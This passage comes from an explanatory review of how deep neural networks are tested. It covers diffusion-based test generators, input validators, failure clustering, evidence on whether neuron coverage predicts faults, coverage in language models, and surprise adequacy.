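*DILLEMA* (2025), which uses a language model and an image generator to alter existing pictures, shows the same difference. People found that 299 of 300 altered images had kept their label, but in a separate check of 100 images that the network had misclassified, they accepted only 82.7%. A tester who wants to know how many failures are real needs the second figure.

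### Generators based on diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step, which lets them generate new images from pure noise. These images look much more like real photographs than those from older generators, but they can still have the wrong label.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same search method with a diffusion model and two older kinds of generator. One was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Two assessors from a pool of 364 judged each misclassified image. These results are for the larger of two mutation sizes.

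| Task | Diffusion: misclassified | Both assessors recognised it | Label kept | GAN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 42 of 96 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 15 of 83 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 5 of 69 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 | 23 of 85 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 | 44 of 99 |

People confirmed 162 of the diffusion model's 429 failures, or 38%. Some of the rest were images on which the two assessors disagreed. The diffusion model was clearly better for photographs and worse for digits, perhaps because it was originally trained on colour pictures. On CIFAR-10 it preserved 37 labels and the GAN preserved 5, a ratio of about seven to one. Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.

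*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a newer tool that controls the image more closely. HyNeA generates an image that the network under test classifies correctly, then adjusts a small network attached to the diffusion model until the classification changes. The search penalises changes to the pixels, which makes it less likely to produce a different object.

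People judged that HyNeA had kept the label in 79% of cases, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based generator, and 29% for Mimicry, which uses a GAN. The comparison was small, with 20 participants and 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from GIFTbench. The assessors chose "unsure" for 2.5% of HyNeA's images, but agreement across the survey was only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can evidently be confident about an image and still disagree, so counting "unsure" answers underestimates ambiguity.

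Another remedy is to keep a generator's output close to typical images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), the two assessors accepted 11 of 25 failing handwritten digits (44%) generated without this restriction, and 80% with a moderate restriction. The restriction probably also reduces the number of unusual images, which are often what a tester is looking for.

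### Can software recognise invalid inputs?

Researchers have built automated validators to avoid checking thousands of images by hand. Most learn what the training data look like and reject anything too different. They often use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. A VAE trained on digits reconstructs other digits well and unfamiliar images badly.

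SelfOracle, originally a tool for detecting unusual conditions in self-driving cars, measures the reconstruction error e(x), the difference between an image x and its reconstruction. It rejects x if e(x) > τ. To set the threshold τ, SelfOracle fits a standard probability curve, the gamma distribution, to the errors on training images. The tester then chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms α, and τ is the value for which

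P(e > τ) = α

Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one in 10,000 images that resemble the training data.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, developed a validator now known as DAIV. It uses a variational autoencoder to estimate an image's probability density and rejects images below a threshold. They set the threshold using a second dataset that clearly did not belong, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier, and chose the value that best separated it from the classifier's own data. DAIV misjudged fewer than 2% of the images in either set. But distinguishing digits from clothes is much easier than distinguishing a damaged digit from an unreadable one.

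Riccio and Tonella report that the two validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which they call a good match. But a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often, because people recognised about 90% of the images. Of the 95 images that people rejected as unrecognisable, DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle 29.

All 29 unreadable images that SelfOracle rejected were house numbers that DeepJanus had drawn in plain black and white. People agreed on whether 76 of these black-and-white images were readable, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of them, including all 46 that people could read. Real photographs of house numbers never look like that, so SelfOracle treated readable and unreadable images alike.

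Both validators mostly misjudged DeepXplore's handwritten digits. They accepted all 18 images that people could not recognise. Of the 75 that people could recognise, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60. The original digits have a completely black background, so a slightly grey one differs from what the VAE has learned, although it hardly affects whether a person can read the digit. DeepXplore's lighting change also turned some digits almost entirely black, and an image with so little in it is probably easy for the VAE to reconstruct.

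For photographs, the validators had the opposite problem and accepted every input, including patchworks of textures in which people saw no object. ImageNet is so varied that the VAE had learned to reconstruct almost any texture.

These validators measure how much an input resembles the training data, not whether it could occur. If a car's training images include no tunnels, a tester who relies on the validator may discard a real photograph of a tunnel. A stricter threshold rejects more nonsensical inputs, but also more of these rare, possible ones.

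Whether a test input is judged valid also depends on the model that estimates the density. The VAE used by Dola and colleagues rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of four digit classifiers, but fewer than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. In Riccio and Tonella's later experiment, however, people recognised every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed. The experiments used different images, but that alone is unlikely to explain rejection rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Dola and colleagues' main finding, that 42% of the tests from three tools were invalid, is therefore better read as the share that one model classified as unlike its training data.

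They also warn that invalid tests can inflate coverage. In one example, 100 accepted DeepXplore images covered 69.2% of a small network's neurons, and adding 100 rejected ones raised this to 80.8%. But the suite had also doubled in size, as with DeepGauge's adversarial examples. Riccio and Tonella cite separate evidence that pursuing neuron coverage can make test images less natural.

A density threshold cannot detect a changed label at all, since a well-formed 6 is a typical digit whether or not it started as a 5. Some newer checks address this by looking for the expected content:

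- For *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026), a detector checked whether the labelled object was still in each of 699 generated images. It agreed with people on 521, or 75%. It rejected 99 images that did contain the object and accepted 79 that did not.
- *XMutant* (2025) used ChatGPT to judge whether altered texts were positive, negative or meaningless, and repeated each question five times because the answers varied.

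A validator that assigns labels is a classifier and, like the second network in DeepXplore, can make the same mistakes as the network under test. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead combines thirteen measures of image quality and similarity to decide whether an input is valid.

### Should a system have to cope with invalid inputs?

There is a good case for testing with inputs outside the domain, because a deployed system may well receive them. Mud can cover a camera lens, and low sun can turn an image almost white. An ordinary program should detect unusable input and return an error, but a standard image classifier cannot do this. Riccio and Tonella point out that an animal classifier will name an animal even if the picture shows a car.

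Dola and colleagues propose a "defensive network", in which a detector passes familiar inputs to the classifier and returns an error for the rest. They would test the classifier only on inputs within its domain, and the detector on a much wider range. An unreadable digit would then be a suitable test for the complete system but not for the classifier alone, and the system would fail if it returned any digit.

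This argument does not turn failures caused by a changed label into real faults. A network that reads a clear 6 as a 6 is right, whatever the image looked like before. But the argument does mean that testers should keep some of the inputs a validator rejects. If they use the same model to filter the tests and to protect the system, they will never see the valid inputs that the system wrongly rejects. In a car, rejecting an unfamiliar but clear road scene could also be dangerous.

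Malicious inputs are another exception. An attacker can choose an image that would never occur by accident, so a failure on such an image can still be a real fault, provided the test's expected label is correct.

### Counting faults instead of failures

In an ordinary program, two failures have the same cause if correcting one line of code fixes both. A neural network's answer depends on many weights together, and developers usually change them by retraining, so there is no faulty line to correct.

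A network can still have a fault in a looser sense, such as a wrong rule learned from biased data. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced a version of Feature Perturbations, gives the example of a network that distinguishes castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. Hundreds of misclassified castles could then count as one fault. The researchers deliberately trained eight such faults into networks and acknowledge that real ones may be less intuitive.

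When nobody knows the causes in advance, researchers group failures that look alike. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) does this as follows:

1. Collect every image that the network misclassifies, from both the training set and the test set.
2. Use an existing image classifier, VGG16, to describe each image with 512 numbers, then add its correct class and the network's answer.
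3. Compress these descriptions so that similar images lie close together.
4. Treat each dense group as one fault, and leave out isolated images.

A test suite detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that fault's group of misclassified images. For one digit classifier, clustering 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images produced 85 groups and left 58 of the test images ungrouped. Each supposed fault accounted for about 14 test failures on average.

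Counting faults instead of failures can reverse a comparison between test suites. A suite with 100 failures from three groups looks better than one with 30 failures from 20 groups by number of failures, but much worse by number of faults. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use the same method and call comparisons based on failure rates highly misleading.

The number of groups is only an estimate, as the 2021 paper acknowledges. It depends on settings such as the smallest permitted group, and on which image features VGG16 extracts. The method also groups failures by the correct class and the network's answer, which may split a single cause into several groups. If blur makes a network fail on every digit, for example, the method could count at least ten faults. A digit classifier can make 90 kinds of mistake, such as reading a 4 as a 9, so some of the 85 groups may be little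 more than pairs of digits that the network confuses. Such pairs cannot account for every group, since a second classifier for the same digits had 137 groups, more than the 90 possible kinds of mistake.

Retraining offers a partial check. The researchers added 85% of a group's images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the other 15%. Improvement on those images would suggest that the group's images have something in common that training can fix, but it would not prove a single cause, because training on similar images tends to help anyway.

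A stricter check requires failures with known causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) uses sets of failures that mix several deliberately introduced causes in different proportions, so researchers can compare the groups a method finds with the known causes. But a method that separates artificial causes may not do as well with the subtler ones that arise in training.

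Even when the images are grouped well, a developer still has to work out what those in each group have in common. CAFD, which is mainly a tool for choosing which images to label, can help somewhat. It uses a model trained on images and captions to match images with words, then estimates how strongly each word is associated with failure. If a network fails on 30% of the training images that match "snow" but only 5% of all images, snow is an obvious thing to investigate. It may still not be the cause, because the snowy images might also be darker than the rest.

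## Does higher coverage find more faults?

The use of coverage to test neural networks rests on three claims. The first is that, of two test suites of the same size, the one with higher coverage reveals more errors. The second is that a search that aims for new coverage finds errors faster than one that does not. The third is that retraining a network on tests that raise coverage improves it more than retraining it on other tests. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a coverage criterion that cannot predict which of two test suites will reveal more errors might still help a fuzzer find errors faster.

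Most studies of these claims report rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and depend only on the order of the values. Kendall's version compares every pair of test suites. Let C be the number of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also reveals more errors, and D the number in which it reveals fewer. If there are no ties, the correlation is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose three suites have coverage of 50%, 60% and 70% and reveal 3, 5 and 4 errors. The 50% suite reveals fewer errors than either of the others, as expected, but the 70% suite reveals fewer than the 60% suite. So τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Spearman's version uses differences in rank, but readers can interpret it in much the same way. Researchers usually call a correlation weak below 0.3 or 0.4 and strong above 0.7.

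### Test suites of the same size

The DeepGauge experiment could not separate the effect of adding errors from the effect of doubling the suite. Chen and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a ResNet-20 network for CIFAR-10 photographs. The first 5,000 test images gave k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images from the Carlini/Wagner attack raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

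Their main experiment used nine networks that classified images, recognised spoken words or steered a car. For each network and each way of altering inputs, they drew 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. The table gives some of the results.

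| Network and alteration | Neuron coverage | Top-k | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, FGSM | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Handwritten digits, Carlini/Wagner | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20), FGSM | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20), Carlini/Wagner | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
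| Steering, parts of the image blocked | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Steering, lighting changed | −0.86 | −0.88 | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.65 |

Strong activation coverage did best of the five criteria, but its correlation was at least 0.4 in only 5 of the 29 combinations of network and alteration. K-multisection coverage reached 0.4 in one combination and had a negative correlation in 13. For the steering network with changed lighting, the suite with the highest coverage would probably have contained few altered images. Correlations with the share of inputs the network got wrong led to the same conclusions.

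The criteria did better when the alterations were large. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM, unlike the other attacks they used on images, is not designed to keep the change small, so its images differ more from ordinary ones and more easily push neuron outputs beyond the range seen in training. This fits the finding that harmless changes to a text raise boundary coverage nearly as much as adversarial ones. In both cases, boundary coverage seems to depend on how unusual the input is.

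Adversarial inputs may affect coverage even if the correlation is near zero. A suite that is half ordinary and half adversarial may be more varied than a suite of either kind alone. Coverage could then rise and fall again as the adversarial share grows, and a rank correlation would largely miss this pattern. But a tester could not use the coverage score to estimate how many errors a suite reveals, because the same score would fit two different adversarial shares.

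Chen and colleagues also tested surprise coverage. An input's surprise is how far the network's activations depart from those seen in training, and surprise coverage measures how widely a suite's inputs vary in surprise. One version correlated at least moderately with the adversarial share for five of the nine networks, and the correlation reached 0.91 for FGSM images of digits. That result depended on the upper limit on surprise, above which the criterion ignores an input. When the researchers lowered the limit to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for digits fell to 0.08, and the correlation for FGSM images on ResNet-20 fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

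When the suites contained only ordinary inputs, no criterion's correlation with the share of errors reached 0.4 for any network. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the networks misclassifying few ordinary inputs, which left the suites with almost the same share of errors. This explanation is plausible for the digit classifier, which misclassified 1.3% of its test images, but less convincing for the two ImageNet classifiers, which misclassified about a third of theirs. The ImageNet suites still had fairly similar error rates, because the researchers drew them at random from the same images.

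Li, Ma and colleagues had suggested a reason for such results in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide up, according to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019). K-multisection coverage, for example, would help expose errors if some sections of a neuron's range contained mostly misclassified inputs. But if almost every section contains a few errors among many correctly classified inputs, the first input to reach a section is probably one that the network gets right. The section then counts as covered, and a later test that reveals an error there adds nothing to the score.

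### Raising coverage on purpose

Suites that happen to differ in coverage may differ in other ways too. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, therefore raised neuron coverage deliberately and measured what else changed. They modified two adversarial attacks, PGD and Carlini/Wagner, so that the attack also tried to even out the activations in a layer. For an image x with label y, the modified Carlini/Wagner attack looks for the change δ that minimises

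c · L(x + δ, y) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ_l KL(a_l(x + δ) ‖ U)

Here L is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to causing an error, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel, and a_l is the list of activations in layer l. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far those activations are from a uniform distribution U, in which all are equal. The constant c sets the weight of the loss, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Evening out activations tends to raise coverage because the researchers, like Pei and colleagues, rescaled the activations in each layer relative to its least and most active neurons. When a few neurons are much more active than the rest, the rest fall below the threshold after rescaling.

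The experiments covered eight networks, including two versions of the DAVE-2 steering network, and used seven values of λ from 0 to 100,000. They produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each. At a threshold of 0.2, the new term raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% relative to its starting level.

Besides the attack's success rate, they measured how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For evenness, they used Pielou's index, which ecologists use to measure how evenly animals are distributed among species. With p_i as the share of predictions that fall in class i, and S classes in all, it is

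J = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i / ln S

J is 1 if a digit classifier's answers are spread equally over all ten classes, and about 0.30 if they are split equally between two. Every suite started with the same number of images from each class, so a low value means the altered images pushed the network towards the same few answers.

| What the researchers compared with neuron coverage | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations of any strength | Results in total |
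|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the attack | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Evenness of the predictions | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. The claim about defects overstates their results. They counted positive correlations only if they were strong, but counted negative correlations of any strength. When correlations of any strength are counted in both directions, 23 were positive and 33 were negative, with no value listed for the other eight. Two were strongly positive, and only one was strongly negative. About two-thirds of the negative correlations were weaker than 0.3. The results therefore show no consistent relationship between neuron coverage and defects, which is still a serious problem for a measure that testers are supposed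 to maximise.

The result for naturalness is more one-sided, but the researchers used automatic scores instead of human judges. One score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images using 2,048 features that an image classifier extracts, so estimates from suites of only 100 images are bound to be rough. The other, the Inception Score, is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the set contains many classes.

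Raising coverage makes predictions less even across classes because some classes activate more neurons than others. An attack that tries to raise coverage pushes images towards those classes, so the suite covers more neurons but reveals fewer kinds of mistake.

### Does coverage guidance speed up the search?

In the DeepHunter experiments, every coverage-guided run found more errors than random testing. But a search that can use gradients can look for errors more directly, and adding a coverage goal can hinder it, as happened in DeepXplore. The effect was larger in experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images when λ, the weight on the coverage goal, was 0, 53% when it was 1, and 35% when it was 100,000.

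These figures partly reflect the difficulty of pursuing two goals at once. Almost any additional requirement would make an attack less successful, so the drop does not show that high coverage itself prevents errors. About 23% of all suites still had a 100% success rate.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepHunter with PGD, which ignores coverage, using 1,000 images generated by each method for each of eight networks. The table shows the share of these images that each network misclassified.

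| Images | Network | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 92.5% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-4 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| House numbers | SADL-1 | 61.7% | 100% |
| House numbers | SADL-2 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | SADL-3 | 64.4% | 100% |

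PGD did better on seven of the eight networks, and its largest change to any pixel was much smaller. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing pixel changes is not entirely fair to DeepHunter. Rotating a white digit on a black background by a few degrees turns some pixels from black to white, although a person still sees the same digit. Yan and colleagues measured the share of images that failed, not the time each method took.

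In another experiment, Yan and colleagues changed the attack to find adversarial examples while limiting any change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time. This is strong evidence that a network can have many errors that coverage would not help a tester find. A fuzzer that keeps only inputs with new coverage would probably discard an input that came close to triggering one of these errors.

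Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with nine models. They added satellite photographs with a higher resolution than the original images, and FGSM, a gradient-based method that needs less computation. The gradient-based methods again caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001, so chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 1,000 tries). To check whether DeepHunter's rotations and blurring were limiting its performance, they built one version that could only use such changes and another that could only alter pixel values directly, such as by changing brightness. The two versions did not differ significantly.

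Gradient-based methods need the network's weights, but this is rarely a reason to prefer coverage, because a tester who can measure the activations of every neuron will usually have the weights too. DeepHunter's advantage is that it can rotate, shift and blur images, which the standard attacks do not do. A tester could make those changes without measuring coverage, but neither study included such a search for comparison.

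### Does retraining on high-coverage tests improve a network?

Yan and colleagues generated a large pool of adversarial examples and picked the ones that raised coverage the most. They added these to the training set in ten batches of 250 and retrained the network after each batch. Coverage rose every time, but none of the eleven measures of how well the networks withstood attacks improved steadily. Across all eight networks, no coverage criterion had a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, with any of these measures.

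The absence of steady improvement is weak evidence by itself. Training involves chance, so even a real upward trend would probably include some setbacks. The additions were also small, since 2,500 images are about 4% of a training set of 60,000 digits. Some coverage scores had little room to rise, because the original digits already covered every neuron in LeNet-1 when neuron coverage used a threshold of 0.1 or 0.3. The low correlations across all the networks are more informative.

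Dong and colleagues ran a larger study, with 100 networks and more than 6,100 GPU hours. They trained 25 networks on digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on the adversarial examples from each method. They measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change to alter the network's answer. They also calculated the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's outputs can change for a given change in its input.

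In one study, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (between −0.16 and −0.29) with the CLEVER score, an estimate of robustness. The only positive correlation, also weak, was for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10. The study measured every network's coverage with the same test set, so any differences in coverage came from the networks. The result shows that a network is not more robust because a given set of images activates more of its neurons, but it does not show whether more thorough tests would have found more errors in that network.

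Their comparison of networks before and after retraining is more relevant. They calculated how much the adversarial examples raised each network's coverage and how much its robustness changed after retraining on them. The only correlation they found between the two changes was negative, for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. With 42 retrained networks for digits and 33 for CIFAR-10, they could detect moderate correlations but could easily have missed any below about 0.2.

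Yang and colleagues designed the most direct test. They altered training images with DeepHunter's transformations and kept those that the current network misclassified. They then retrained the network on either the misclassified images that raised coverage or those that did not, and repeated the process with the retrained network. Both groups were misclassified images made by the same transformations, so they differed mainly in coverage.

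The retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A small benefit is still possible, since two of the values are not far above the usual limit of 0.05. But a developer choosing which failing images to retrain on has no good reason to calculate their coverage. Similarly, in Vekariya and colleagues' 2026 fuzzing study, retraining worked about equally well whichever of seven criteria had guided the fuzzer.

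### Different methods, different errors

Retraining on one method's failing images often does little to fix the errors that another method finds. Yan and colleagues retrained each network on either images from DeepHunter or adversarial examples from PGD, then measured its accuracy on both kinds of image. The table shows results for three of the eight networks. Brackets give the change in accuracy from the original network, in percentage points.

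| Network | Retrained on | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (LeNet-1) | DeepHunter | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
| Digits (LeNet-1) | PGD | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | DeepHunter | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
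| House numbers (SADL-1) | DeepHunter | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| House numbers (SADL-1) | PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Retraining on DeepHunter's images gave almost no protection against PGD. Retraining on PGD's images lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images for the five networks that classify photographs or house numbers. It slightly raised accuracy for all three digit classifiers, so Yan and colleagues overstate the result when they say that retraining on PGD's images cannot help against DeepHunter. After retraining on DeepHunter's images, VGG-16 classified only 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes.

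These results are the best argument for continuing to use tools like DeepHunter. Although PGD has a higher success rate, a developer who tested only with PGD would miss weaknesses to rotation, blur or changes in lighting, which a camera is much more likely to encounter than precisely calculated noise.

But the results do not show that coverage finds these other weaknesses, because DeepHunter also differs from PGD in how it alters images. Yang and colleagues found that retraining with gradient-based methods helped no more against the version of DeepHunter that only alters pixel values than against the version that rotates and blurs. They conclude that the two approaches find different defects even with the same transformations. But the transformations still differed, since brightening an image shifts all its pixels in one direction, while PGD picks a direction for each pixel separately. The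 paper's comparison of failing images with and without new coverage suggests that the kind of transformation matters more than the coverage.

### Coverage in language models

Neuron coverage is harder to apply to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because they process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and each neuron has a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged these activations into one value per text before calculating coverage. This simplifies the calculation, but it can hide an unusual response to one token. If a neuron's activation is 12.8 for one token and 0 for the other 127, its average is 0.1.

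The threshold matters as much for language models as it does for image classifiers. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 ordinary texts, which covered every neuron in BERT, an early language model, at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so adding adversarial texts could hardly raise those scores. In Llama 2, the same number of texts covered 96.6% of neurons at 0.25 but only 37.1% at 0.75.

One result is more favourable to coverage than the rest. In decoder-only models, such as Llama 2, adversarial texts raised neuron coverage at the 0.75 threshold by 4.1 percentage points and harmlessly altered texts raised it by 1.9, a statistically significant difference. But in the other two types of model, the gap at the same threshold was only 0.2 points, so a tester would need to check the model in question before relying on this gap.

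Coverage also gave a fuzzer little help in finding errors. Guidance by criteria that track individual neurons increased the number of adversarial texts found by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% according to its introduction. A tester would have to weigh this gain against the computing time needed to measure coverage for every new text, which could instead be used to try more texts without guidance.

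Ren and colleagues had better results when they used coverage to measure variety. Suites with more widely spread texts had higher coverage in 26 of 33 configurations, and suites with a more even mix of classes had higher coverage in 30. This could help a developer notice that a suite is too uniform, although counting labels is an easier way to check the mix of classes.

Some criteria become impractical at this scale. Checking one of Sun and colleagues' MC/DC-style criteria can require comparing every pair of tests, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 texts. Ren and colleagues left it out because it needed too much computation, and they ruled out others whose computation grows exponentially. Their largest model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. Testers without access to a model's internals cannot calculate any of these criteria.

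### What the studies count as a fault

Most of this evidence concerns adversarial examples. Harel-Canada et al. use an attack's success rate as the defect detection rate, and Yan et al. and Dong et al. judge a network mainly by how well it resists attacks. A defender of coverage can reply that it is meant to reveal gaps in ordinary testing, such as a missing kind of road or weather, and that these studies hardly examined such gaps.

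An adversarial example usually lies very close to an image that the network classifies correctly, so there is little reason to expect it to activate a new set of neurons. Coverage could therefore be a poor guide to adversarial examples but still help testers find unfamiliar scenes, such as tunnels missing from the training data.

The objection also weakens the original case for coverage, because Ma and colleagues used adversarial examples to show that their criteria could help reveal defects. Tests with ordinary inputs have not been encouraging either. Chen and colleagues found no correlation above 0.4 when their suites contained no adversarial inputs. However, they drew those suites at random from standard datasets, so they did not test whether coverage can identify a suite that lacks a whole category of scenes. A fairer test could take networks that fail in tunnels, remove all tunnel scenes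 from some suites but not others, and check whether coverage distinguishes the two groups of suites.

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, because trying to increase it may sacrifice other qualities of the tests. They say they do not consider it useless, but they suggest that researchers look for methods that aim to find defects while also producing realistic inputs and varied outputs.

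### Why a neuron is not like a line of code

Researchers disagree about how well coverage works even for conventional software. Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their result to *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, a 2014 study of such software by Inozemtseva and Holmes. Yan and colleagues, presenting at the same conference as Harel-Canada in November 2020, say many studies have established a link between code coverage and software quality.

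Statement coverage can reveal gaps in testing, however strongly or weakly it correlates with fault detection. A test cannot expose a bug in a line without running that line, so low coverage shows that part of the program is untested, although high coverage proves little. For example, a suite that has run only 40% of a program cannot have found any bugs confined to the other 60%.

Higher neuron coverage does not guarantee that tests will find more faults. A network's errors usually come from many weights acting together, and nearly every input passes through most of those weights. A photograph can therefore expose an error without activating any new neurons. Yan and colleagues showed this with attacks designed to leave coverage unchanged. A neuron that stays below the activation threshold can also contribute to a wrong answer, so it is not necessarily untested.

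Yan and colleagues suggest the deeper difference is that programs behave discretely and neural networks continuously. Running a new statement usually means the program is doing something it had not done before. When a neuron's activation rises from 0.49 to 0.51, it crosses a threshold of 0.5, but the network's calculation has hardly changed. They think the meaning of a network's state may lie in all its activations together rather than in which neurons are on.

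Coverage criteria for ordinary software also have a clear order of strictness. A test suite that takes every branch of a program also runs every reachable statement, so a developer of critical software can demand the stricter criterion. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the criteria for neural networks have a similar order, so a developer who replaces neuron coverage with a more detailed criterion cannot assume that it will catch everything neuron coverage would.

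Repair also works differently, because retraining may adjust every weight in a network. Dong and colleagues say the retrained network can be so different from the original that it is like a new model. The developer can still use the old tests to check it for errors, but has to measure their coverage again because the same images may now activate different neurons.

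## What other measures of a test suite have been proposed?

Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria score a test suite by the activations it reaches, but higher scores have not reliably corresponded to finding more faults. Other researchers have measured how far the tests differ from the training data, whether they detect faults deliberately introduced into the network, and which input features they cover. Some rank individual inputs by the network's uncertainty, so that people can start by labeling those most likely to reveal errors.

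### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argued that a good test suite should range from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones. They proposed two ways to measure an input's surprise, both of which compare its activations with those of the training data.

The likelihood-based version (LSA) estimates how densely the training data fill the space around the input. Let a(x) be the list of activations for input x in a chosen layer, R the training set, and K a bell-shaped function that is largest when its argument is zero. Then

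LSA(x) = −log( (1/|R|) · Σ_{r ∈ R} K(a(x) − a(r)) )

When fewer training inputs have similar activations, the density is lower and the surprise is higher. For a classifier, R contains only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as x.

The distance-based version (DSA) uses two neighbours. Let r₁ be the training input closest to x in the same predicted class, and r₂ the training input closest to r₁ in any other class:

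DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(r₁)‖ / ‖a(r₁) − a(r₂)‖

Suppose a network reads an image as a 4, and the nearest training image of a 4 is at a distance of 2. If the nearest training image of another digit is at a distance of 8 from that training 4, the surprise is 2/8, or 0.25. If the first distance were 6 instead of 2, the surprise would be 0.75. DSA is defined only for classes, so it does not work for a network that outputs a steering angle.

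Surprise coverage turns these values into a score for a whole suite. It divides the range from 0 to an upper limit U into equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. For one digit classifier, with U = 2 and 1,000 sections, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 46% of the sections when surprise was measured by DSA. The limit is necessary because an irrelevant input, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier, can be arbitrarily surprising. But Chen and colleagues found that the choice of limit can change the results completely.

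Surprise works better as a score for single inputs. The networks were wrong most often on the ordinary test images with the highest surprise. Surprise also distinguished adversarial examples from ordinary images. Kim, Feldt and Yoo measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random ordinary image, so guessing gives 50%. With DSA on all neurons, the AUC was 97% to 99% for digits, depending on the attack, and 72% to 93% for CIFAR-10 photographs.

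They also retrained networks on 100 altered images drawn from the lowest quarter, half or three-quarters of the surprise range, or from the whole range. The whole range worked best in 13 of 23 set-ups. In one set-up, a digit classifier's accuracy on FGSM images was 28.69% with the whole range and 15.60% with the lowest quarter. The paper reports this as an increase of 77.5%, but the figures give 84%. Each wider range also contained more surprising images, so the experiment does not show whether the gain came from variety or only from surprise. Retraining on the top quarter alone would have separated the two effects.

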